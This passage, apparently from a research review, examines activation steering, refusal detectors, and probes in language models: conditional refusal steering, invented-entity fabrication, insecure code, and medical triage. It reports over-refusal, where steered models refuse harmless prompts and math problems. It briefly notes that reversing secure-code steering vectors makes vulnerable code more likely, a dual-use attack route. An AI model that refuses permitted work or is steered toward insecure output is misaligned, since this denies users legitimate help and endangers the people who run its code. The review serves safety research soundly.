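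These tests drew on the same datasets as some of Latent Guard's own examples. The harmless-but-refused requests come from XSTest, a set of safe prompts with alarming words such as "strangle", and Latent Guard's pool of harmless examples included other XSTest prompts. Its harmful pool included prompts from Sorry-Bench, the source of the harmful-but-accepted requests.

Latent Guard did much worse on unfamiliar material. On ToxicChat, a collection of real messages to chatbots, Llama Guard 3 recognized 92.6% of safe messages and 47.2% of unsafe ones. The Qwen2 version of Latent Guard recognized 80.1% and 34.0%, and the Llama-3 version 83.5% and 31.7%. The Llama-2 version caught 72.7% of the unsafe messages but wrongly flagged 64.7% of the safe ones. On a moderation dataset from OpenAI, the Qwen2 version caught between 20% and 51% of the harmful texts, depending on the category. Adding only about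 50 harmful examples from the same dataset raised this to between 83% and 95%. Zhao and colleagues report this improvement only for harmful texts, so its effect on false alarms is unknown.

### Refusal steering without a condition

A detector only classifies requests. To change the model's answers, developers can steer along the refusal direction. *Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) added this direction to ordinary prompts in eight models and raised refusal rates by 4 to 39 percentage points, while random directions of equal size changed them by at most 2 points.

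However, applying the refusal direction to every prompt also makes models refuse harmless requests. *AlphaSteer* (Sheng, Shen and colleagues, 2025) added it strongly enough that three models refused 99–100% of disguised harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B then answered only 4.0% of the safe XSTest prompts, down from 92.4%, and Gemma-2-9B answered 6.0%, down from 82.0%. Qwen2.5-7B still answered 71.6% of the safe prompts, but its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, fell from 96% to 1%.

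Weaker steering makes a model refuse fewer harmless prompts, but also fewer harmful ones. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found this trade-off for every steering direction it tested. On Qwen2.5-7B, *OPIUM* (2026) found that a refusal vector lowered the attack success rate from 32.5% to 14.1%, but also lowered the share of harmless but suspicious-sounding prompts answered in full from 56.3% to 38.4%. Optimizing the vector both to block attacks and to preserve answers to harmless prompts raised full answers to 61.3%, but the attack success rate went back up to 27.5%.

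### Steering on a condition

Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, proposed to switch the refusal vector on only for certain prompts. Their method, CAST, uses a condition vector *c*, which serves to recognize a kind of prompt, and a behavior vector *v*, which produces refusal. At a chosen layer it computes

*h*′ = *h* + *f* · α*v*,

where *f* is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The condition compares the activation *h* with the part of it that lies along *c*. If *h* is (3, 4) and *c* points along the first axis, that part is (3, 0), and its cosine similarity with *h* is 0.6. CAST holds this number against a threshold θ. When the condition holds, the model refuses for the rest of the answer.

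To build the condition vector, Lee and colleagues generated 90 harmful prompts in each of 45 categories and paired them with harmless instructions from Alpaca, a set of everyday tasks. The vector is the main axis along which the two groups' activations differ. An automatic search then chose the layer, the threshold, and whether steering switches on above or below that threshold. For the open model Hermes 2 Pro, the search chose layer 7 and a similarity below 0.048. The condition vector therefore need not point toward harm, as long as some threshold separates the two groups.

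They tested CAST on 450 new harmful prompts from Sorry-Bench and 500 new Alpaca instructions. The table gives the percentage refused before and after applying CAST, for three of the seven models.

| Model | Harmful, no steering | Harmful, CAST | Harmless, no steering | Harmless, CAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 Chat | 45.8 | 90.7 | 0.0 | 2.2 |
| OLMo SFT | 53.1 | 86.2 | 5.2 | 6.0 |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3 | 83.3 | 1.0 | 2.4 |

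Llama-2-chat 13B, a model with extensive safety training, refused 88.4% of the same harmful prompts and 3.0% of the harmless ones. CAST therefore brought models with little such training to about its level without changing their weights. The condition can also be a topic. Lee and colleagues combined conditions so that a model refused both hate speech and requests for legal opinions. They also reversed the comparison so that it answered only one kind of question, as a health assistant might. Refusal directions can also help prevent fabricated answers, since a model can decline a question about something that does not exist.

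CAST did badly on prompts unlike those used to set it up. Sheng and colleagues ran it on Llama-3.1, Qwen2.5 and Gemma-2, and all three models got every math problem wrong, both on GSM8K and on a harder set, because CAST's condition misclassified the problems as harmful requests and triggered refusals. XSTest, which tests for over-refusal using safe prompts that contain alarming words, would have missed this failure, since the share of its prompts that the models answered fell by only 2 to 6 points.

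Kwon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *ALTSTEER*, found the same collapse even though they set the threshold with CAST's own search. Chua and colleagues found a milder version, in which Llama-3.1's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 74.4% to 58.0% and its refusals on XSTest rose from 10.9% to 28.3%. All three teams were promoting competing methods. The pattern is still plausible, because Lee and colleagues chose the threshold to separate harmful prompts from everyday instructions and tested it on more prompts of those two kinds. That procedure does not determine which side of the threshold a math problem will fall on.

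### Later methods

Kwon and colleagues compared CAST with newer selective methods. AdaSteer sets the steering strength for each prompt from both the harmfulness and the refusal direction. SafeSwitch uses a probe to decide when to intervene. Their own method, ALTSTEER, switches on when the activation at the end of the prompt has a positive average similarity with the refusal direction. The table gives the percentages of harmful BeaverTails prompts refused, XSTest prompts answered and GSM8K problems solved.

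| Method | Llama-3.1: harmful refused | Llama-3.1: XSTest answered | Llama-3.1: math solved | Qwen2.5: harmful refused | Qwen2.5: XSTest answered | Qwen2.5: math solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 74.9 | 93.6 | 74.6 | 81.4 | 96.8 | 82.9 |
| CAST | 83.2 | 87.6 | 0.4 | 86.1 | 93.2 | 1.1 |
| AdaSteer | 75.2 | 94.4 | 71.8 | 80.2 | 90.4 | 7.4 |
| SafeSwitch | 88.8 | 78.8 | 73.8 | 90.2 | 74.4 | 82.1 |
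| ALTSTEER | 73.8 | 93.6 | 74.3 | 82.1 | 95.2 | 83.2 |

SafeSwitch refused the largest number of harmful requests and preserved math performance, but it also refused many more XSTest prompts. ALTSTEER did not have this side effect, but it hardly changed how many harmful requests the models refused, because its trigger detects a refusal already under way. Correction is most needed when a model recognizes a request as harmful but is about to answer it. In Zhao and colleagues' analysis, the model's hidden states at the end of such prompts resemble those for accepted requests.

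AlphaSteer computes the push from the activation itself, *h*′ = *h* + λΔ*h*, instead of using a yes-or-no condition. It chooses the matrix Δ so that Δ*h* is close to zero for a sample of harmless prompts and close to the refusal direction for harmful ones. Suppose harmless activations were always (3, 0) or (5, 0) and harmful ones were always (3, 2). A matrix that ignores the first number and maps a 2 in second place to the refusal direction would leave every harmless activation unchanged. Real activations don't separate this cleanly, so Sheng and colleagues take the axes on which harmless prompts vary least and treat the variation there as zero.

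The three models refused between 92% and 98% of disguised harmful requests, up from between 21% and 48%. The share of XSTest prompts they answered fell by at most 3 points, and their GSM8K accuracy by at most 1. These are the best results of any steering method covered here, but they come from the method's inventors, who did not test it on larger models or reasoning models. The method also protects only harmless prompts that resemble the sample.

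*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) also used different vectors for detection and steering, in Falcon-Mamba, a model without attention heads. A probe checks each prompt once, and if it detects harm, the method amplifies a separately computed refusal direction throughout the answer. On 100 harmful prompts, each with an ending optimized on the model itself to draw a harmful answer, the method cut the attack success rate from 22% to 6%.

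### Blocking a request or changing the answer

If the desired answer is a plain refusal, steering adds little to a good detector. Once the detector flags a request, software can return a fixed message or pass the request to a person or a stricter model. This approach has no steering strength to tune and cannot fail halfway through an answer.

False alarms are the main reason to choose a gentler response than blocking, and they matter more in practice than in tests because most real requests are harmless. Kwon and colleagues' detector caught 76.5% of harmful prompts in Llama-3.1, and 95.9% of the prompts it flagged were harmful. But about two in five of their test prompts were harmful, and their figures imply that the detector flagged about 2% of the harmless ones. Suppose 100 of 10,000 requests were harmful. At the same error rates, the detector would flag about 77 harmful requests and about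 210 harmless ones, so blocking every flagged request would stop nearly three harmless requests for every harmful one.

ALTSTEER is meant to make the response itself more useful. It adds a direction from bare refusals toward refusals that give a reason and suggest a safe alternative. As the answer proceeds, this push grows and the push toward refusal fades. In Llama-3.1, the share of harmful requests that received an alternative rose from 24.5% to 74.6%. But 18.0% of those alternatives were unsafe, compared with 8.6% before, so the share of harmful requests that received an unsafe alternative rose from about 2% to about 13%. Qwen2.5 already offered alternatives to most harmful requests, and ALTSTEER slightly lowered the share of its alternatives that were safe. Kwon and colleagues concede that rewriting a finished answer may give better results where a second pass is practical.

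Blocking cannot fix over-refusal, because the user still needs an answer. Latent Guard can classify a refused request as harmless, but something must then change the model's response. Lee and colleagues showed that subtracting the refusal vector when a condition is met can suppress refusals on chosen topics. Combining this with Latent Guard would make the detector's misses more dangerous, because it would weaken the model's refusals of harmful requests that the detector had classified as harmless. On ToxicChat, the Qwen2 and Llama-3 versions of Latent Guard classified about two thirds of the unsafe messages as harmless.

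Training can instead link the two signals, without written rules about what to refuse. Chua and colleagues fine-tuned models so that the harmfulness and refusal directions both activate on harmful requests and neither does on harmless ones. The average attack success rate over four kinds of disguised request fell from 43.0% to 9.2% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 63.2% to 13.3% in Qwen2.5-7B. Refusals of safe XSTest prompts also fell, from 10.9% to 3.5% in Llama and from 9.1% to 2.6% in Qwen, whereas ordinary fine-tuning on the same data raised them to 23.9% and 33.9%, respectively. General ability scores stayed the same.

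Coupling helped least with requests whose disguise kept the harmfulness signal low, because the training strengthens an existing signal. For some other disguises, Chua and colleagues found that the signal was missing from the prompt but appeared once the model began to write the harmful answer. They therefore trained on the first 32 tokens of the answer as well as on the prompt.

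## Invented entities, output format and insecure code

Zhao and colleagues' harmfulness and refusal directions raise the question of when a direction that can be used to detect a problem can also be used to change the model's answer. Three other behaviors help answer it: wrapping data in unwanted formatting, making up facts about things that don't exist, and writing code with known security flaws.

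Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, compared formatting and invented entities in the chat version of Gemma-2-2B. They measured the angle between the direction that detects a behavior and the direction that controls it. The study is a preprint. Its models have 1 to 9 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to the much larger models behind commercial chatbots.

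### Code fences around JSON

JSON is a text format that programs use to exchange data. Chat models often put it inside a code fence, a pair of markers that makes the text display neatly but can break a program that expects bare JSON. In tests on simple arithmetic questions such as "What is 73+28?", Gemma always added a code fence unless instructed not to in the prompt, and it always followed that instruction.

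The last step of a language model compares the final activation with a stored vector for each token in the vocabulary. The better the match, the more probable the token. Moving the activation toward a token's vector therefore makes that token more likely. Galeone and colleagues took their format direction straight from these stored vectors,

*d*_format = (*w*_brace − *w*_fence) / ‖*w*_brace − *w*_fence‖,

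where *w*_brace belongs to the opening brace that starts bare JSON and *w*_fence to the fence marker. They added this direction in the last six layers, where the model settles which of the two tokens comes first. Below a strength of 2.5, Gemma fenced every answer. At 3.5 it fenced none, and every answer was valid JSON with the right result. None of 100 random directions of equal size removed the fences, and neither did any of ten directions made from pairs of irrelevant tokens.

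For code fences, the same vector also detects the behavior, since activations from fenced and clean answers lie at different distances along it. This is a very easy case, though, because the direction consists of the two tokens the model is choosing between, and the choice is over after a single token. A one-line instruction worked equally well.

### Questions about things that don't exist

Gemma usually names a capital when asked for that of Norlandia, an invented country. Galeone and colleagues wrote 50 questions about invented entities and 50 matched questions about real ones. From layer 5 onward, a probe separated the two groups with an AUROC of 1.000 on held-out questions. One feature of a sparse autoencoder responded to 88% of the invented entities and none of the real ones. Gemma still made up an answer for about 70% of the invented entities.

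The probe may be detecting that a name is unfamiliar rather than that the thing it names does not exist. The length of the name's input vector, which is available before the first layer runs, correctly classified 83% of the questions. Galeone and colleagues argue that the signal reflects more than the wording, because one attention head also separated obscure real entities from common ones (AUROC 0.993). But familiarity would explain that result equally well.

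Steering along the data-driven detection direction reduced refusals and so increased fabrication, though Galeone and colleagues do not state by how much. This direction is the difference in mean activations between questions about invented and real entities at the last prompt token, and it separates the two groups perfectly. Amplifying the sparse-autoencoder feature by up to 50 times left refusals unchanged and reduced the number of correct answers about real entities by two. Silencing the 500 most discriminating neurons in layer 15 had no effect.

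A direction built from the vocabulary worked better. Galeone and colleagues averaged the stored vectors of words that open a cautious answer ("I", "Unfortunately", "There", "It", "This") and subtracted the average for words that open a confident one ("The", "In", "Paris", "Tokyo", "1"). Adding this direction at a strength of 15 lowered fabrication from about 70% to about 40%, and Gemma still refused none of 50 real questions. They call it a detection direction because it also separates invented from real entities almost perfectly. But it is built from the opening words of cautious answers, so it is also a direction for producing such answers.

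### The angle between detection and control

Galeone and colleagues built a refusal direction the same way, by contrasting "No", "cannot", "doesn't" and "I" with "The", "Yes", "is" and "It". Its cosine similarity is 0.12 with the vocabulary-based detection direction, an angle of about 83 degrees, and −0.06 with the data-driven direction.

Two random directions in a space of *n* dimensions typically have a cosine similarity with magnitude about 1/√*n*. Gemma's activations have 2,304 dimensions, so the typical magnitude is 1/48, or about 0.02. The cosine of 0.12 between the detection and refusal directions is above chance but still small. Steering with a vector of length 15 along the detection direction moves the activation only 0.12 × 15 = 1.8 along the refusal direction.

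A feature that perfectly detects invented entities can have no effect on whether the model refuses. Suppose activations had two numbers, with invented entities at (4, 1) and real ones at (0, 1), and the model refused only when the second number exceeded 3. A probe that reads the first number would classify every entity correctly, but adding any amount to that number would never produce a refusal.

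Galeone and colleagues found a vocabulary-based cosine between 0.12 and 0.20 in all four chat models they tested (Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B). For Gemma-2-2B, it was 0.1197 in the base version and 0.1200 after chat training. They conclude that pretraining fixes the angle and argue that an artifact of word choice would not recur across unrelated vocabularies.

That argument is weak, because they used the same words in every model and the two word lists overlap. Both directions promote "I" and oppose "The", while "It" counts for caution in one and against refusal in the other. If the vectors of different words were equally long and at right angles, this overlap alone would produce a cosine of 0.11. (The net overlap is one word with weights 1/5 and 1/4, which gives a dot product of 0.05, and the two directions have lengths √0.4 and √0.5.) Real word vectors don't meet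 these conditions exactly, but the near-constant 0.12 may still largely reflect the choice of words. The cosine of −0.06 does not have this problem, because its detection direction comes from activations, and it is also close to zero.

### Copying the name

At the last layer, invented and real entities differ by 49.8 along the detection direction, which is 6.9 times the average difference along 2,000 random directions, yet this clear signal has little effect on the answer. Galeone and colleagues argue that a habit of copying the entity's name outweighs it. When asked about Norlandia, Gemma assigns about 99% probability to "Nor", the first piece of the name, as its next token. The rest of the activation, which they say consists mostly of this copying, is typically about twelve times as large as the part along the detection direction. When they deleted the detection part entirely, the probability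 of "Nor" hardly changed.

This explains why the signal has little influence on the first token, but it explains less clearly why Gemma fabricates, since an answer that begins with "Norlandia" can still go on to say that no such country exists. The imbalance is also even larger for real entities, so it is a general feature of how Gemma produces text. Llama-3.2-1B is harder still to explain, because it has much the same angle between detection and refusal, yet it refused all the invented entities. Galeone and colleagues take this as evidence that detecting and acting are separate computations, but leave open how Llama connects the two.

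### The 15-degree rotation

If the detection direction points almost at right angles to refusal, one remedy is to turn it partway. Galeone and colleagues started from the vocabulary-based detection direction and mixed in some refusal:

*d*(θ) = cos θ · *d*_det + sin θ · *d*_⊥,

where *d*_⊥ is the part of the refusal direction at right angles to *d*_det, scaled to length 1. At θ = 15°, the mixture has weights of 0.97 on detection and 0.26 on refusal. Its angle to the refusal direction shrinks from 83 to 68 degrees, so a push of length 15 now moves the activation about 5.6 along the refusal direction, up from 1.8.

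The test used 115 new questions. Thirty were about things with obviously invented names, and 30 were about invented things that sound plausible, as in "Who signed the Treaty of Valmora?". The other 55 were about real things, including obscure ones and places like Vanuatu whose names might sound made up. The table gives the percentage of questions that Gemma refused.

| Questions | No steering | Rotated, α = 10 | Rotated, α = 15 |
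|---|---|---|---|
| Obviously invented (30) | 40 | 57 | 73 |
| Plausibly invented (30) | 13 | 33 | 60 |
| Real (55) | 0 | 0 | 1.8 |

Refusals on plausible inventions rose from 4 to 18, a large gain. The 1.8% is one refusal in 55, on a question about Bosch's painting *The Garden of Earthly Delights* that Galeone and colleagues call arguably borderline. With a sample this small, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 10%.

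The evidence that the rotation itself helps is much weaker. The 115-question test did not compare it with an unrotated push. Galeone and colleagues picked the angle in an earlier trial with 20 invented entities, of which Gemma refused 60% without steering. An unrotated push raised this to 85% and a 15-degree rotation to 90%, a difference of one question. All six angles from 0 to 90 degrees gave between 80% and 90%. They acknowledge that this trial was too small to separate the angles. They report random-direction controls for code fences but not for the rotation, so a safer reading is that pushing Gemma toward the opening words of cautious answers makes it refuse more often.

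The push also had an effect in some other models, at very different strengths. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a strength of 5 raised refusals of questions about invented entities from about 40% to 93% without causing any on 15 real questions. Llama-3.2-1B already refused all the questions about invented entities, so the researchers pushed it the other way. At a strength of −1, it fabricated 80% of its answers about invented entities but still answered the 15 real questions correctly. The push had little effect on Gemma-2-9B, the largest model in the study.

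### Why the angle does not predict success

Galeone and colleagues tested whether the angle predicts if steering will work and concluded that it does not. A developer could have computed it from the model's weights before trying to steer. The angle does seem to fit the two cases, since it is zero degrees for code fences, which steering removes, and 83 degrees for invented entities, which steering only partly controls.

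The zero for code fences comes from comparing a vector with itself, because they used the same vector to detect the fences and to remove them. When they built a separate detector from activations on fenced and unfenced answers, it was nearly at right angles to the direction that removes the fences. When both behaviors are measured this way, the cosine between detector and steering direction is close to chance for each, although steering works on one and largely fails on the other.

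There is also no single detection direction to compare with the refusal direction. The data-driven and vocabulary-based detectors for invented entities both separate the groups almost perfectly, but the cosine between them is only 0.11. In a space of 2,304 dimensions, many directions can separate two small groups of questions, and they can point almost anywhere relative to refusal.

Galeone and colleagues used a functional test to check whether the direction that controls a behavior also detects it, and the results differed between two behaviors. The code-fence direction detects code fences with an AUROC near 1, but the refusal direction detects invented entities with an AUROC of only about 0.7. The test requires a control direction that already works, so it cannot replace trying one. The evidence covers only two behaviors in one small model.

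### Models that explain the flaws they write

Code is a more practical test, because the flaws are serious and a short instruction does not reliably prevent them. *The Format-Reliability Gap* (Sandoval, 2026) summarizes a preprint by Sandoval and others, *Surgical Repair of Insecure Code Generation in LLMs*. A model may write code with a buffer overflow (writing past the end of the memory set aside for some data) or an SQL injection flaw, where the program pastes user input into a database command and so lets an attacker type in commands of their own. If asked a minute later whether the code has a vulnerability, the same model will often name the flaw, explain the danger and write the fix.

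Sandoval's team traced the security signal through the network. They report that early layers detect the risky pattern, that the signal has no effect through the middle layers, and that the pressure to produce fluent, well-formatted output outweighs it in the final layer. They therefore built a separate steering vector for each type of vulnerability to strengthen the signal there. This reduced insecure output by up to 74%, with almost no extra computation and no retraining.

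"Up to" marks the best case, and the average reduction may be much lower. A 74% reduction would lower an insecure rate from 50% to 13%. Sandoval writes that general code quality holds, but in his summary he gives no figure for this and mentions no random-direction control. It is therefore unclear how much steering damages working programs and how much of the drop is specific to these vectors. He lists as open questions whether the single-layer account holds for other architectures and sizes, whether several vectors work together when a program has several risks, and whether steering still works on inputs designed to evade it. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as a Security Tool* (2026), Sandoval adds that an attacker could use the same methods to find and steer a behavior.

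That attack is realistic. *A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code* (2025) built vectors that steer models away from vulnerable code and showed that reversing the steering makes vulnerable code more likely. Some vectors taken from one model also made other models' code more secure.

### How much the models recognize

*SoK* (2026), a review of work on secure code generation, supports part of Sandoval's diagnosis. It finds that models usually have the relevant security knowledge but fail to apply much of it when they have to write working code that resists attack. It calls this the knowledge–actuation gap. Knowledge and behavior most often agree for flaws with one well-defined defense, above all SQL injection, so the gap may be widest where there is no standard fix. Further security training did not close the gap. Three of the review's four worked examples come from a version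 of Qwen2.5 fine-tuned for security, and the training had changed where the failures occurred.

The claim that models recognize flaws when asked is less well supported. *A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code* reports that even the best models have significant trouble identifying vulnerable code when prompted, and that probes on their activations do better. Naming the specific flaw is better evidence of recognition than just answering "yes", but a fair test would also include secure programs, as Guo and colleagues included true claims.

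Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) offer an alternative to the single-layer account in *DeepGuard*. They probed each layer of code models for signs of vulnerability and found them easiest to detect in a band of intermediate-to-upper layers. The signs were harder to detect toward the end, where the activations mainly serve to predict the next token. They therefore trained models on signals combined from several upper layers and added light steering at run time. In five code models, this raised the share of programs that were both secure and correct by an average of 11.9% over strong baselines.

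### One vector per flaw or one for all

Using a separate vector for each flaw is awkward when a program may contain several, because someone has to choose which to add. *Many Repairs, One Direction* (2026) found that a single vector per model can cover a family of flaws, in this case misuses of cryptographic functions. This "repair vector" is the difference between the model's activations on matched pairs of programs, one secure and one with a specific misuse. Each pair shares the same task and surrounding code, so the vector reflects the repair more than the topic.

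Across five models, the repair vectors fell into clear groups by type of misuse. CrypSteer uses a direction the groups share rather than a separate vector for each. It scales the repair vectors to a common size, finds the main axes along which they vary, and picks one on which repairs for the different types of misuse point the same way. For example, suppose repairs of one misuse average (2, 3) and repairs of another average (2, −3). They differ most along the second axis, where they cancel out, but both move by 2 along the first, so a push along the first axis helps with both.

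The shared direction made generated code safer overall in all five models. It also helped with types of misuse that the researchers had left out when computing it, which is good evidence that it captures more than the particular flaws in its examples. Cryptographic misuse is a narrow category, though, and these results don't show that the same direction would prevent other flaws, such as buffer overflows.

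### Keeping the code working

A model can avoid vulnerabilities by writing code that does nothing, much as it can avoid falsehoods by saying "I have no comment", so evaluations must also measure whether the code works. Wendlinger, Kowatsch and colleagues note in *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) that when benchmarks test security and function together, existing methods for securing generated code are still not good enough for practical use.

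*Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation* (2026) measured the security and correctness of code from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on questions that it had not used to set up the steering. The vulnerability rate *V* is the share of programs that CodeQL, a code scanner, flags for the flaw in question. Because scanners miss some flaws, *V* is a lower bound on the true rate if false alarms are rare. The correctness rate *C* is the share of programs that GPT-4.1 judges to work. GPT-4.1 agreed closely with a human annotator (Cohen's kappa was about 0.87, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). For three types of flaw, the researchers also ran the programs against tests. Steering attention heads reduced vulnerabilities and improved correctness, so security and correctness need not conflict.

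Its joint score, *C*(1 − *V*), has the same weakness as ITI's combined score on TruthfulQA. Suppose 80% of programs work and 30% are vulnerable. The joint score is 0.8 × 0.7 = 56%. But if every vulnerable program also works, only 50% of programs are both working and secure. The overlap is likely to be high, because the usual complaint about these models is that their code works but is insecure. *SoK* avoids the problem by counting a program as a success only if it both works and is secure.

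### Competition near the output

Galeone's and Sandoval's teams both describe models that register the problem early, but something else determines the output near the end. In Gemma, this is copying a name, and in the code models, it is producing well-formatted text. The accounts differ on what is wrong with the signal, and therefore on the remedy. If the security signal is merely outweighed, strengthening it should help, and Sandoval reports that it does. In Gemma, strengthening the data-driven signal backfired, which suggests that it lacks a useful connection to refusal.

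Neither account has strong evidence that competition is the cause. A direct test would weaken the supposed competitor and check whether the model's own recognition then controls the output without a push. Galeone and colleagues came close to this test when they removed attention from layer 17 onward, since attention carries the name to later tokens. Refusals of invented entities rose from 60% to 75%, and correct answers about real ones fell from 100% to 95%. That is the direction their account predicts, but their samples are too small for a difference of this size to mean much.

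How researchers build a vector may matter more than where the competition takes place. Gemma's data-driven direction, which failed, was built by comparing two kinds of question. CrypSteer's vector comes from comparing secure and insecure programs, and ITI's from comparing true and false answers, so both already describe a change in the output. Zhao and colleagues' harmfulness direction is an exception, since it was also built by comparing kinds of request but still made Llama-3 refuse most harmless ones. Gemma refuses some questions about invented entities and makes up answers to others, so one could compute the difference in means between those two groups. That would vary the behavior while keeping the kind of question roughly constant, but Galeone and colleagues do not report trying it.

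## Missed emergencies in medical triage

In medical triage, the sorting of patients by how urgently they need care, Basu and colleagues steered a model along the difference between hazards it had flagged and hazards it had missed, the kind of comparison that Galeone and colleagues had left out. They also tried three other methods. Most errors remained, which they took to suggest "fundamental limitations of inference-time representation-level steering". Their data support a narrower conclusion, because one method helped and the others were weak tests.

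### What the probe found

The study used 400 cases. In each, a model read a patient's message or a note about a visit, then had to say whether it contained a hazard and what to do about it. A physician wrote 200 cases, 132 with a hazard and 68 without. The other 200 were real messages from patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes, and only 12 contained a hazard. Three physicians agreed on the labels. The models answered in free text, and a program counted a case as flagged if the answer contained a listed phrase, such as "call 911", "emergency room", "call your doctor" or "same day".

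Qwen 2.5 7B flagged 65 of the 144 hazards (45.1%) and 40 of the 256 harmless cases (15.6%). Basu and colleagues then trained a probe at each of Qwen's 28 layers, using activations averaged over all the tokens of each input. The best probe, at layer 23, reached an AUROC of 0.982. They subtract Qwen's 45.1% from this and report a gap of 53 points, but comparing accuracy is fairer. The probe classified 96% of the cases correctly and Qwen's answers were correct for 70%, a gap of about 26 points.

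Some of that gap may come from how the researchers assembled the cases. The physician supplied 132 of the 144 hazards but only 68 of the 256 harmless cases, so a classifier that recognized only the source of each case would reach an AUROC of 0.83. The probe must have detected more than the source, because it made about 15 errors in 400 cases, and even if all of them were on the physician's harmless cases, it classified the other 53 correctly. But those 15 errors could also include all 12 hazards in the real messages, so the overall figures do not show that the probe can find a hazard in an actual patient's message.

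The probe also reached 0.964 at layer 0, where the model has done almost no processing. Averaged activations at that depth mostly reflect which words the message contains. The probe may therefore rely heavily on vocabulary, such as drug names and alarming symptoms, and detecting those words does not show that the model has recognized that the patient is in danger.

### Overwriting concepts and features

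Steerling-8B, a model from Guide Labs, has a layer designed for corrections, called a concept bottleneck. The layer scores the text from 0 to 1 on each of 33,732 named medical concepts, and the model uses these scores in part of its later computation. Researchers steer the model by overwriting some of the scores. For each case, Basu and colleagues picked the 20 concepts most associated with its type of hazard and set their scores to fixed values.

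Setting the hazard concepts to 0, which switches them off, worked best among the fixed values from 0 to 1. On the physician's 132 hazards, this corrected 17 of 85 misses but disrupted 25 of 47 correct detections, so the number of detected hazards fell from 47 to 39. Switching off randomly chosen concepts corrected 26 misses and disrupted 29 correct detections. The difference between the two interventions was not statistically significant.

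Both results are similar to what a second set of answers would give with no intervention. Steerling's baseline answers were sampled from its next-token probabilities, and they flagged 36% of the hazards. If the model flagged hazards at that rate regardless of their content, new answers would correct about 30 of the 85 misses and lose about 30 of the 47 detections.

The hazard concepts also had nearly the same average score in detected hazards (0.053) as in missed ones (0.051), and 99.92% of all concept scores were below 0.01. Steerling flagged 35% of hazards and 30% of harmless cases, so its answers barely distinguished them, and Basu and colleagues did not train a probe on it. Without evidence that Steerling recognizes hazards, the experiment cannot test whether steering would make its answers reflect that recognition.

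No ready-made sparse autoencoder existed for Qwen, so they trained one on layer 14. Of its 16,384 features, 3,695 responded differently to hazards and harmless cases. They set the 20 features most associated with hazards to their average level in detected hazards, then to twice that level, and passed the autoencoder's reconstruction to the next layer. This changed no answers, and neither did changing random features.

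Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated for the edit. But replacing a layer's activations with an imperfect reconstruction normally changes at least some wording, even if no feature is altered, so an exact zero in every condition suggests the edit may never have taken effect. The autoencoder was also poor. It was trained on 62,662 activations, fewer than four per feature, and its representations were not very sparse, with an average of 1,455 features active at once. The researchers acknowledge that an autoencoder trained on more text might isolate hazard features better.

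### Steering from missed to flagged

Activation patching usually means copying activations from one run of a model into another and checking whether the output changes accordingly. Basu and colleagues use the term for something closer to ITI. They took the difference between the mean activations for the 65 hazards that Qwen had flagged and the 79 it had missed, scaled it to length 1, and added this direction *d* to the activation at the last token with strength α.

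The researchers chose the layer using the logit lens, which applies the model's final step to an earlier layer to show which tokens rank highest there. Words such as "911" and "ambulance" did not rank near the top at any layer. This is unsurprising, because they applied the lens at the end of the prompt, and few answers begin with "911". The ranks of these words differed most between flagged and missed hazards at layer 22, so the researchers patched there.

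The fourth method, probe-based steering, uses the same kind of difference at layer 23, where the probe was most accurate. The probe's accuracy determined the layer but not the steering direction, which is only moderately aligned with the direction that separates hazards from harmless cases (cosine 0.50). The two methods are almost the same experiment on neighboring layers. The table gives corrections and disruptions for both, with the random-direction control.

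| Strength α | Patching, layer 22 | Probe-based steering, layer 23 | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 corrected, 6 disrupted | 5 corrected, 5 disrupted | 7 corrected, 7 disrupted |
| 5 | 16 corrected, 5 disrupted | net gain of 10 | 3 corrected, 9 disrupted |
| 10 | not tested | 19 corrected, 4 disrupted | not run |

At a strength of 1, steering did no better than a random push. At 10, it corrected 19 of the 79 misses and disrupted 4 of the 65 detections, so the number of flagged hazards rose from 65 to 80 (45.1% to 55.6%). If corrections and disruptions were equally likely, a split this lopsided would occur about one time in 400. The researchers did not test a random push of 10 because they ran out of their four-hour computing budget. A random push of 5 did more harm than good, so one of 10 probably would not have matched this gain.

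More seriously, Basu and colleagues do not report how many of the 256 harmless cases Qwen flagged under steering. Pushing Qwen's activations toward those of flagged cases could simply make it more cautious, so that it recommends urgent care more often whether or not there is a hazard. Of the real messages, 6% contained a hazard. In 1,000 such messages, a 10-point gain in sensitivity would catch about six more of the 60 hazards, while each point added to the false-alarm rate would produce about nine more false alarms among the other 940.

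The steering result may also be too optimistic for new patients, because it comes from the same hazards used to compute *d*. The baseline answers were sampled at random, while the steered answers always used the most probable token. If the researchers compared the two, some of the changes may come from the different way of choosing tokens, which would explain why even tiny pushes seemed to correct about as many answers as they disrupted.

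### Scoring by keywords

The list of phrases missed many good answers. Qwen often addressed the care coordinator, with advice such as "contact the patient's healthcare provider", while the list contained "call your doctor". A refined list raised Qwen's baseline from 65 to 105 of the 144 hazards (72.9%). If the refined list kept all the original detections, 40 of the 79 "misses" were hazards that Qwen had flagged in different words.

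Basu and colleagues argue that this does not bias their estimates of steering's effect, because they scored steered and unsteered answers the same way. But they also used the original list to decide which cases counted as flagged when they computed *d*. The direction may therefore partly represent a way of phrasing advice, and some of the 19 corrections may only be rewordings of answers that were already adequate. On the other hand, a cleaner split into flagged and missed cases might have produced a better direction.

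Many of the physician's 132 hazards were not emergencies. Thirty-seven concerned privacy or failure to take prescribed medicine, where a good answer need not mention a doctor or an ambulance. Steerling missed 29 of these but flagged all six cases involving suicide risk, cardiac emergency or poisoning by over-the-counter drugs. Basu and colleagues do not give this breakdown for Qwen.

### Fundamental limitations

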